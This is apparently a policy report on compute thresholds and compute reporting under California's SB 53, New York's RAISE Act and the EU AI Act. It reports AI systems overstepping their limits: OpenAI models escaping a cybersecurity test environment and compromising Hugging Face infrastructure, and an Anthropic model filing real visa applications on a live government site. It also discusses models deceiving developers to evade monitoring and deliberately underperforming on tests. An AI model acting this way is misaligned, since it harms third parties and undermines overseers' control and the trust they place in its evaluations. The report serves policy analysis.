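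New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

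Illinois followed in 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) credits the California law with inspiring both the New York and Illinois frameworks. The report describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. AEI also considers required transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

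A company can publish a full safety framework and report every incident without saying how many chips it used. That makes sense if the aim is to hold companies to their safety promises, but it works less well for verification. A regulator checking whether a company has left a model out of its reports has no list of training runs to start from.

### Compute as a reported item in Europe

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

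The second half of that deadline makes the notice useful because it can require notice before training starts. If a company decides on 1 February to start a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, it already knows the model will pass the threshold, so the notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If the deadline ran only from when the model crossed the threshold, a large cluster could finish the run before the notice arrived. The notice has to include the compute total.

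The technical documentation also covers training time, energy use and any other relevant details of training, but Annex XI doesn't list the cluster's location.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP for the heavier duties |
| Notice that a model has passed the line | None | Within two weeks, often before training |
| Compute total | Not required | In the notice and the documentation |
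| Training time | Not required | In the documentation |
| Energy use | Not required | In the documentation |
| Cluster location | Not required | Not listed |

The AI Office and national authorities can get the documentation on request and must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter document, which doesn't have to include compute, training time or energy. The public has no right to any of these figures. For a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Office receives the compute total without asking but has to request the rest of the documentation.

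Officials who have all three figures can check them against each other. Suppose a developer documents 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 60 days of training on H100s. At 35% utilisation, that takes about 24 million chip-hours, or roughly 16,700 chips running throughout. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use about 17 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer reported 5 million, officials would have good reason to ask why.

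However, the Act lets a developer estimate its energy use from the compute if it doesn't know the actual figure. The two numbers would then agree even if the compute total were wrong, so officials need to know whether the energy figure came from a meter.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

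### The break-in at Hugging Face

A serious incident tested both systems in July 2026. Herbosch (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and told the AI Office.

California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). "Threshold" could refer to either of two requirements for reporting. The incident must involve one of the developer's frontier models, which depends on compute, and it must fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which depends on harm.

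Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. If he is right, every model involved was trained with less than 10^26 operations, because a single model above that level would have been enough to meet the threshold. But McCandlish works for a competitor of OpenAI, and leading developers don't publish the compute totals needed to check his claim.

The definition of an incident is easier to check, because it is in the law. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

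| Kind of incident | Harm the law requires | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | The target was another company's systems, and nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level on the known facts |
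| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | The escape looks like a loss of control, but without an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | A materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Possible, depending on how the models escaped |

The deception clause is the only one under which the break-in might have counted. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to elicit deception against OpenAI itself, so the exception for tests might not apply. But someone would have to show that the models had deceived the company instead of finding a technical way out, and that this had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

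The definition was therefore probably enough to exclude the break-in, whatever the models' compute. If McCandlish is right, the compute threshold would also have excluded it on its own. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have made the models count as frontier models, but nobody would have had to report what they did unless the deception clause applied. If the models were below 10^26, widening the definition to include any serious break-in would not have required a report either, so California needed to change both the definition and the threshold.

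### How the law came to miss it

The compute threshold mattered less in an earlier version of SB 53, which also covered foundation models below it. Late amendments removed those models from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law only encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

The law's whistleblower protections still follow the old approach. They cover safety staff at frontier developers, who can report a danger from any foundation model, whatever its compute. An OpenAI employee who had seen a catastrophic risk in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could have told the Attorney General and been protected from retaliation, although the company had no duty to report an incident with the same model.

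Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The break-in would have been much more likely to meet that definition. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident.

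But SB 1047's initial threshold would have been the same 10^26 operations, and the bill also required training to cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach that cost. If the models in the Hugging Face case were below 10^26, SB 1047 would probably not have covered them either, at least in its first years.

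### Why the incident was reportable in Europe

Herbosch concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is in the EU's systemic-risk class but outside SB 53. The Act also defines harm more broadly. A "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, without SB 53's minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

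The EU's voluntary code of practice for large models is more specific about cyberattacks. Companies that sign it have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A rule like that depends less on whether anyone can estimate the cost of the damage.

The doubt about future incidents is understandable because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. An AI company might argue that this exemption covers an accident during internal testing of an unreleased model. If the company had already released an earlier version, the Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't apply, because its guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model. That reply wouldn't work for an entirely new model, even though developers know least about a model's abilities when they first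 test it.

The duty to report existed in July 2026, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August. OpenAI's report to the AI Office therefore shows that a large company will sometimes report weeks before it can be fined, but it doesn't show that the enforcement system works.

### California's November 2026 report

On 18 September, Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents that had worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Moses, the order asked state agencies to study measures including mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

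The Government Operations Agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives its main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.
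- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have tested plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, and should require transparency about how far companies have automated AI research.

Baseline standards for "all AI companies" would be a big change from SB 53, which places almost no duties on companies below 10^26 operations. Compute would no longer determine whether a company has to meet any safety standard.

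States would still find it hard to do without some kind of threshold. A five-person start-up that fine-tunes a small model could follow a short list of basic rules, but the state could hardly send independent testers to every stage of its work. The state has to decide which companies get such expensive oversight. It could still base that decision on compute, or it could use revenue, test results or a combination.

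The recommendations would also make run milestones and cluster locations more useful than they are under SB 53, because the state would need them to schedule tests during training and to check that a company had obeyed a shutdown order. To enforce a cap on self-improvement, the state would need reports on chip use like those in the December bill.

Newsroom America reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum. California can't act on most of it immediately. According to Moses, state bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause or the state uses another route, such as the budget or emergency powers. A bill passed in September 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

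### The yearly review of definitions

SB 53 also has a procedure for updating its compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The official schedule, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates up to 2039 and shows no report filed so far.

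The California Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell early that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it.

No single measure satisfies all five criteria. Compute does well on early notice but badly on outside verification, and test scores do the reverse. The Department will probably have to recommend a combination of measures or decide which criterion matters most.

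The instruction to consider other laws is also hard to apply, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 while the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act uses 10^26. If Congress enacted that definition, the Department would have to align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allowed. A federal law could therefore keep California's threshold at 10^26 without overriding SB 53.

The law directs the Department to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development. This standard is relative, so it may conflict with the law's aim of preventing catastrophes if the largest training runs keep growing. For now, the standard and the aim are both reasons for a lower threshold, since McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some frontier models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

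The Department also lacks the compute totals of the leading models, the evidence it most needs to judge whether 10^26 still identifies the frontier. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report these totals. The Department collected comments through a public web form that closed on 1 June 2026. It told respondents not to include confidential information and warned that the state might publish their answers under their names, so a developer could hardly use the form to submit a secret total. McCandlish's post appeared six months after the form closed.

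A confidential yearly report of each large developer's biggest training compute totals would fix much of this. Even if California stopped using compute to decide which developers its law covers, it would need those totals to know whether stopping was the right decision.

### Who should be able to move the line

Lawmakers have tried several ways of changing a threshold:

| Law or bill | Who can change the line | Limits |
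|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as passed | The Legislature | The Department of Technology only recommends |
| SB 53, earlier version | The Attorney General, for the definition of a "large developer" | Through formal rulemaking |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The Government Operations Agency | The original figures would have stayed until it adopted new ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | The federal regulator | Can raise the line but not lower it |
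| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Parliament and member states can object |

According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the Attorney General's power was meant to keep the bill responsive to technological change. Legislators later removed that power in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* describes how the older bill would have adapted to change. An agency would have set the compute figures by regulation, and the dollar figures would have risen with inflation.

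The European Commission can move the general threshold. Unlike California, it can also place an individual model below 10^25 in the systemic-risk class if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to consider criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality of the data, test results and the number of users. The Commission could therefore impose the heavier duties on the developer of a highly capable distilled model without changing the rules for other developers.

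The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it helps developers plan. A company about to spend $70 million on a training run wants to know which laws will apply when the run ends. A number in a statute makes that clear, and a company can't lobby an agency to change it for one model. If an agency could move the threshold every few months, some developers would have to prepare for duties that never applied to them, and others would acquire duties halfway through a run. New York could also copy California's number more easily than it could copy an agency's judgment.

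A high fixed compute threshold also spares small firms, but SB 53's revenue test already spares them most of the burden. If the Legislature lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would still not have to write a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. It would have to publish a short transparency report for each new model it released, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. These duties are modest for a company that can afford a training run of about $7 million.

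The case for a flexible threshold is that a fixed one goes out of date while legislators are still discussing it. Suppose the Department recommends 10^25 operations in January 2027, the Legislature agrees in September, and the change takes effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in January 2027 would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in January 2028, so the new threshold would already be too high to cover new models with that ability.

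Bommasani and colleagues had warned California about relying on compute alone. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, a news story about their report, quotes their description of compute as an "initial filter" and their advice to also consider early risk evaluations and the effects of models in use. Adjusting such a filter carries little risk, because a mistake leaves a developer with some paperwork rather than a cancelled release. Changing the threshold is harder to defend when a company that crosses it must stop training or wait for permission.

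A compromise would let an agency set the compute threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 operations once a year, with six months' notice. Developers would know the lowest threshold they might face, and only the Legislature could set one outside that range. A new threshold should apply only to training runs that start after it takes effect. However, developers should have to report incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, to the state regardless of the threshold when training began.

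## What reporting costs developers and what it reveals to rivals

Reporting training compute takes little work for developers or regulators. Developers usually know the figure already, but their staff still have to prepare a report, and officials have to read it and store it safely. If the report gets out, competitors may learn something from it, and that loss of secrecy is harder to estimate than the paperwork.

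### The work of filing

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the Federal Register that its 2024 reporting proposal would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that each company would spend about 333 hours if 15 filed, the most the Bureau expected. If only five filed, each would spend 1,000 hours.

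Those hours cover both the short notice and the answers to the Bureau's detailed questions. The Bureau gave no breakdown, but the notice must account for very few of the hours.

The Bureau didn't convert the hours into money either. Rinehart cites a Californian cost assessment that puts a lawyer's wage at $100.61 an hour. At that rate, 333 hours would cost about $34,000, or 0.05% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a run at the threshold.

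Industry groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. The highest estimate in Rinehart's article is $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, from Peko Wan, chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. At the same lawyer's wage, that is 5,700 to 8,100 hours for each company, more than the Bureau expected from the whole industry. But the estimated annual cost is only about 1% of the cost of one threshold-sized run.

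Official estimates of the time and money that paperwork requires are often poor. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer under the Bureau's rule. Their estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. According to AEI, the same method gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours for New York's RAISE Act, or roughly one full-time employee. The estimates for the Bureau's rule differ fourfold, which suggests that they are guesses, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

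Europe has no comparable figure for compute reports. The European Commission published a cost assessment with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, before legislators added the duties on general-purpose models.

Most of the work in reporting a compute total probably comes from applying the counting rules. The developer has to find the jobs that generated synthetic data, separate abandoned runs from useful ones, and combine records from several cloud companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests shared accounting tools and a standard format for cloud usage reports, so that companies don't each have to invent their own.

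Regulators can also avoid asking for the same facts repeatedly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, so policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models. A company with six versions of one base model could report the base model's training compute once and list the small amount added for each version.

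A fixed filing cost weighs more on smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in November 2026 that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). For a $7 million run at that threshold, $34,000 of paperwork would be about 0.5% of the computing cost, ten times the share for a run at 10^26 FLOP. That is small if developers only have to file a report, but the objection is much stronger if the threshold also triggers audits and months of testing.

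### The work of reading

If fifteen companies filed every quarter, they would send 60 notices a year, which one analyst could read. It would take more people to check the notices against cloud bills and power records and to follow up on the answers.

California's estimates give some idea of the cost of a wider system. The state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The money was to pay for eight staff and outside consultants, and covered investigations and enforcement as well as reading reports.

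The same numbers appear in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July 2025 version of the bill. That version would have required companies to send incident reports to the Attorney General. Under the final law, companies send them to the Office of Emergency Services, so part of the cost has presumably moved there.

Costs rise quickly when officials have to evaluate what companies submit. California's Legislative Analyst's Office expected a proposed ballot measure on AI to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. Under the measure, officials would have reviewed companies' protection plans, evaluated proposed expansions of AI capability and certified independent evaluators.

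### When a compute total is a trade secret

American federal law sets two main tests for a trade secret. The information must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law has a similar definition.

A company can meet the second test by limiting the figure to employees who need it, having them sign confidentiality agreements, and asking regulators to treat it as confidential. The figure remains secret if the company gives it to a regulator on those terms, but not if the company publishes it. DeepSeek, for example, could no longer claim its published chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 as a secret. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP made that upper limit public, but the exact totals could still qualify as secrets.

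The economic value of a training compute total depends on the model. A competitor would gain most from the total for an unreleased model, because it reveals a plan that the competitor can still respond to. The total for a three-year-old model that nobody uses is worth very little. For recent models, outside estimates have large errors, which supports the companies' case for confidentiality because it suggests that rivals can't easily work out the exact figure.

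Not every compute figure is a trade secret. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. Rivals can usually infer that a listed model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can also list a model trained with less because of its capabilities.

### What a rival could work out

Suppose a company reports that a new model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival could combine that total with other facts:

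| What the rival knows | Calculation | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| The total, and that its own equally capable model took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^26 ÷ 6 × 10^25 | The other company needed a quarter of the compute |
| The total and the model's size, 200 billion active parameters | 6 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) | The model trained on about 50 trillion tokens |
| The total and the length of the run, 30 days | 6 × 10^25 ÷ 2.6 million seconds | The chips averaged 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which takes about 67,000 H100s at 35% utilisation |
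| The total, the launch date of 1 September, and that a cluster of this size opened on 1 March | 1 March plus 30 days | The company spent at most five months on later training, testing and internal use |

A rival that compares the totals learns that a better method exists, but not what it is. That can still be very useful, because the rival might move staff from building a larger cluster to looking for better algorithms, more confident that they exist.

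A change in total training compute from one model to the next can also suggest a change of strategy. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's shift toward post-training, but it relies on uncertain estimates. If OpenAI had published both totals, every competitor could have seen the drop on the day GPT-5 launched.

Such hints matter because leading companies spend so much on finding out what works. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company behind the frontier can skip many expensive experiments if it learns which ideas succeeded elsewhere. However, it can also learn from publications and rumours, study a released model's behaviour, or train on a leading model's output. It usually learns more about method from these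 sources than it would from a compute total.

The token count in the table is a more specific clue, since it shows how the company balanced the size of the model against the amount of data. But the calculation is correct only if all the compute went into pre-training. If 30% went into reinforcement learning, the model was pre-trained on only 35 trillion tokens. The rival also needs to know the model's size, which companies often keep secret. Anthropic disclosed neither the parameter count nor the architecture of Claude Opus 5, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. A rival that knew that model's compute total would still have to guess its size, perhaps from its speed and price.

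The length of the run can reveal how good the company's engineers are. If the rival knew from other sources that the cluster had only 50,000 H100s, it could calculate that the engineers achieved about 47% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. A rival achieving only 30% would have a reason to recruit them.

A notice about a planned run is therefore more sensitive than a compute total for a released model, because a competitor could learn from it when the next model might appear and bring forward its own launch. A regulator that needs advance notice should expect companies to ask for stronger protection of that information.

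### A leaked report and leaked weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying for the training run or the research behind it, and can remove its safeguards with a little further training.

Someone who steals a compute report, unlike someone who steals a model's weights, still has to design and train a model. The compute figure may save them some experiments, but it becomes less useful as methods improve. SB 53 partly reflects this difference. It treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but has no such category for a leaked report.

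Run metadata can do more damage when a report also contains security details. A cluster's address, combined with a description of its guards and network defences, could help someone steal the model weights. The questions in the 2024 proposal covered both training plans and security. A regulator could reduce the risk by storing compute totals and security descriptions in separate systems and giving different staff access to each.

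### Protection in government hands

The Defense Production Act would have barred publication of everything companies submitted under the 2024 proposal unless the President lifted the ban, according to the Federal Register text.

A company that volunteers a figure outside such a survey would rely mainly on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. The exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that it protects at least commercial information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A compute total that a company has never published should qualify, provided the agency promises confidentiality when it asks for the figure.

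California's protections apply to the documents that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires. The bill exempts three kinds of report from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, reports of risks from internal use, and reports by employees. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use reports. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security.

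The list of exemptions doesn't include a separate compute report. If California began to collect compute totals, legislators would need to add an exemption for them, or companies would have to rely on the general exceptions in the records law.

SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Attorney General could therefore ask for it if a redaction looked suspicious.

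Under Article 78 of the AI Act, European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion duty could make it hard for a regulator to keep several years of compute totals for deciding whether to move a threshold, so the regulator should state that purpose when it first requests the totals.

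All these rules limit what officials may release. They can't prevent hackers from breaking into the regulator's computers, so collecting less information is still the surest protection.

### The argument over publication

Bachler and colleagues at Our World in Data, a website that publishes research on global problems, argue that companies should have to publish their compute totals. They want to know how much recent progress has come from more compute and how much from better methods, which they call "know-how". If compute has driven most of the progress, AI could slow down, because compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections that take years to build. If know-how has driven most of it, capabilities could keep rising quickly and leave governments little time to react.

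They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. People at the time could see that output was growing. To judge how far it might grow, they needed to know whether the growth came from longer working hours, which are limited to 24 a day, or from better machines, which could keep improving.

The proposal is easy to carry out because the companies already have the numbers. Ritchie thinks they could publish them by the end of the day, whereas a public system for reporting security incidents would take time to build. A reader replied that companies count FLOP in different ways, so the figures wouldn't be consistent. That is a good reason for companies to publish their counting method with the total and for a regulator to set one method for everyone.

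McCandlish explained the companies' position three days before the Our World in Data article. IT之家 reports that laboratories generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that sharing Anthropic's information put it at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret. He limited that disadvantage by giving an upper limit for most of the company's models and no exact totals.

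Companies seem more willing to share when a competitor does. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely publish their loss curves, and describes Anthropic's publication as a response "in kind" to OpenAI's. A legal duty would remove the problem of who goes first, because each company would disclose its own totals and receive everyone else's. The exchange would still be unequal, because a company with unusually efficient methods would reveal the size of its lead, and foreign competitors outside the law could read the figures without publishing their own.

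Some compute information is already becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose information about their business to investors. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) argue that Anthropic's October filing omitted contracts to buy computing power that the rules required it to include, and that the securities regulator should ask for more. Those contracts could show how much capacity the company has bought, but not how much of it went into each model.

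### Ranges, delays and private reports

A company could publish a range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP instead of the 6 × 10^25 in the earlier example. A rival who knew the model's size could then infer only that the training data was between 25 and 83 trillion tokens, which is too wide a range to copy the recipe from. The range would still answer Our World in Data's question much better than an outside estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

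Even ranges reveal some information. Within a day of McCandlish's statement, a commenter in the backslashN thread used it to guess which Claude models fell below 10^26. Publishing a range for each named model would make such guesses unnecessary.

A company could also publish the exact training compute total a year after releasing a model. By then, competitors would have newer methods of their own, and researchers could use the figure to measure how quickly algorithms had improved. But governments would get the figure a year late, so they would be slow to learn if progress had come to depend mainly on know-how.

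If only the regulator receives the totals, rivals learn nothing unless the figures leak, and officials can use them immediately, but the public has to trust the officials' interpretation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to handling evidence about the risk of losing control of AI this way, because the science is too young for anyone to rely on a private judgment and researchers can't develop safety standards from evidence they can't see. A compute total is much easier to interpret than that evidence, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and outside researchers could improve them if they had the data.

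Anthropic has tried a form of private disclosure with an outside evaluator, METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material.

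A regulator could publish combined statistics, such as the number of runs above 10^26 operations and their total compute. If only a few companies were included, these statistics could reveal individual companies' figures. With two companies, for example, each could subtract its own compute from the total to learn the other's.

These options can also be combined. A developer could give the regulator the exact total when training ends, publish a range at launch, and release the exact figure a year later. Officials would have the number in time to act on it, and outside researchers could later check the officials' conclusions.

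## Compute records compared with tests, internal records and model internals

Providing test results, internal records or access to a model's weights takes more of a developer's time and reveals more confidential information than reporting a compute total does. A regulator should therefore ask for them when a compute total doesn't answer its question. How often that happens varies a lot among the regulator's five questions.

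### Which models and companies to watch

Before a model exists, a regulator has little information to use except compute. The developer already has an estimate of the training run's size, but its internal records at that stage are mostly plans and budgets, and officials have to know about a project before they can ask to see them.

The best reason to collect compute information is that it can give regulators advance notice of large training runs. An office with one testing team and a list of the year's planned 10^26-operation runs can contact those companies months before release, ask how they will protect the weights, and schedule its tests. Without the list, it may first hear about a model when the company announces it.

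But if a dangerous model is missing from the same list, officials probably feel safer than before even though they aren't. If Sam McCandlish's account of the 2026 Claude models is right, officials with a perfectly accurate list of runs above 10^26 FLOP could have examined every model on it and wrongly believed that they had covered Anthropic. Using compute only to select models for testing has the same problem, since a model below the threshold is never selected, as the screening example showed.

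Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They advise governments to keep the option of replacing the metric as well as changing the threshold value.

Officials can use other kinds of information to find some of the models that a compute list misses. They can run a short benchmark on any released model for the price of a subscription, and a small model with a surprisingly high score deserves a closer look. This works only after release, so it misses models that a company keeps for its own staff. Internal records can reveal those models, and can also identify any larger models that produced a small model's training data.

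Weights help in one narrow case, when an examiner needs to know whether one model is a modified copy of another. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so the examiner can often recognize a copy by comparing the two sets. This could expose a company that had presented someone else's powerful model as its own small project. The comparison is much less useful for detecting distillation, because the new model has its own weights and learns from the original only through its output.

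Officials can't test the model or demand the records of a developer they don't know exists, and such a developer sends them no forms. Their best chance of finding it is probably an outside record, such as a cloud bill or a new data centre's power connection.

### When to look

Run metadata is the best source for this question because much of it consists of dates. The other sources are mostly useful for correcting or updating those dates.

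A company might report that employees will start using a model on 1 June, while its access logs show that an engineer outside the training team sent the first prompt on 19 May. Test results can also be a reason to run the next round of tests sooner than planned, for example if a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks at one checkpoint and 45% at the next.

A regulator with access to the weights can check whether the model in use is still the one it tested by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. If the current hash differs from the one taken at testing, someone has altered the model, but the regulator cannot tell from the hash whether the change matters.

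Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Running such a system through milestone reports would take little effort. For example, a test report might be valid until the developer adds 5% to the model's training compute or gives it internet access. A one-line notice from the developer would then end the report's validity, without anyone having to repeat the tests to find out that they were out of date.

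Some important events do not coincide with a training run's milestones. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live US State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. A regulator that knew the start, end and release dates of every run would still have had no reason to look on the days the model filed them.

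A dangerous ability might also appear between scheduled tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### What a model can do

A regulator can use a compute total to estimate roughly how capable a model should be. This is most useful for noticing strange test results. If a developer trained its new model with six times as much compute as its last one, but the new model did worse on hacking tasks, that result needs explaining. The training may have gone badly, or the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do.

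Compute records can also help explain test results. When METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, it needed to know about training compute to rule out larger training runs as the cause.

Tests measure ability directly, but they only establish a minimum. A model that fails to break into a practice network may still be able to do it, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or allowed too little inference compute, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Developers take this last possibility seriously, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

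An examiner who has the weights can raise the minimum estimate of a model's capability, for example by removing its refusal behavior or briefly training it on tasks similar to the dangerous one, and then testing it again. If the model succeeds after a few hours of training, it probably had most of the ability already. But the examiner still can't establish a maximum, because someone with better tools and a year to work might get more out of the same weights.

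Internal records show what a model does in real work, which short tests measure poorly. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

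The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the public version might reasonably have waited for the next report, while one who had read the private version would have wanted to talk to the company that week. Neither official could have worked out the speed-up from total training compute, because the speed-up depends on how much of the research the company's AI systems do.

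### How a model behaves

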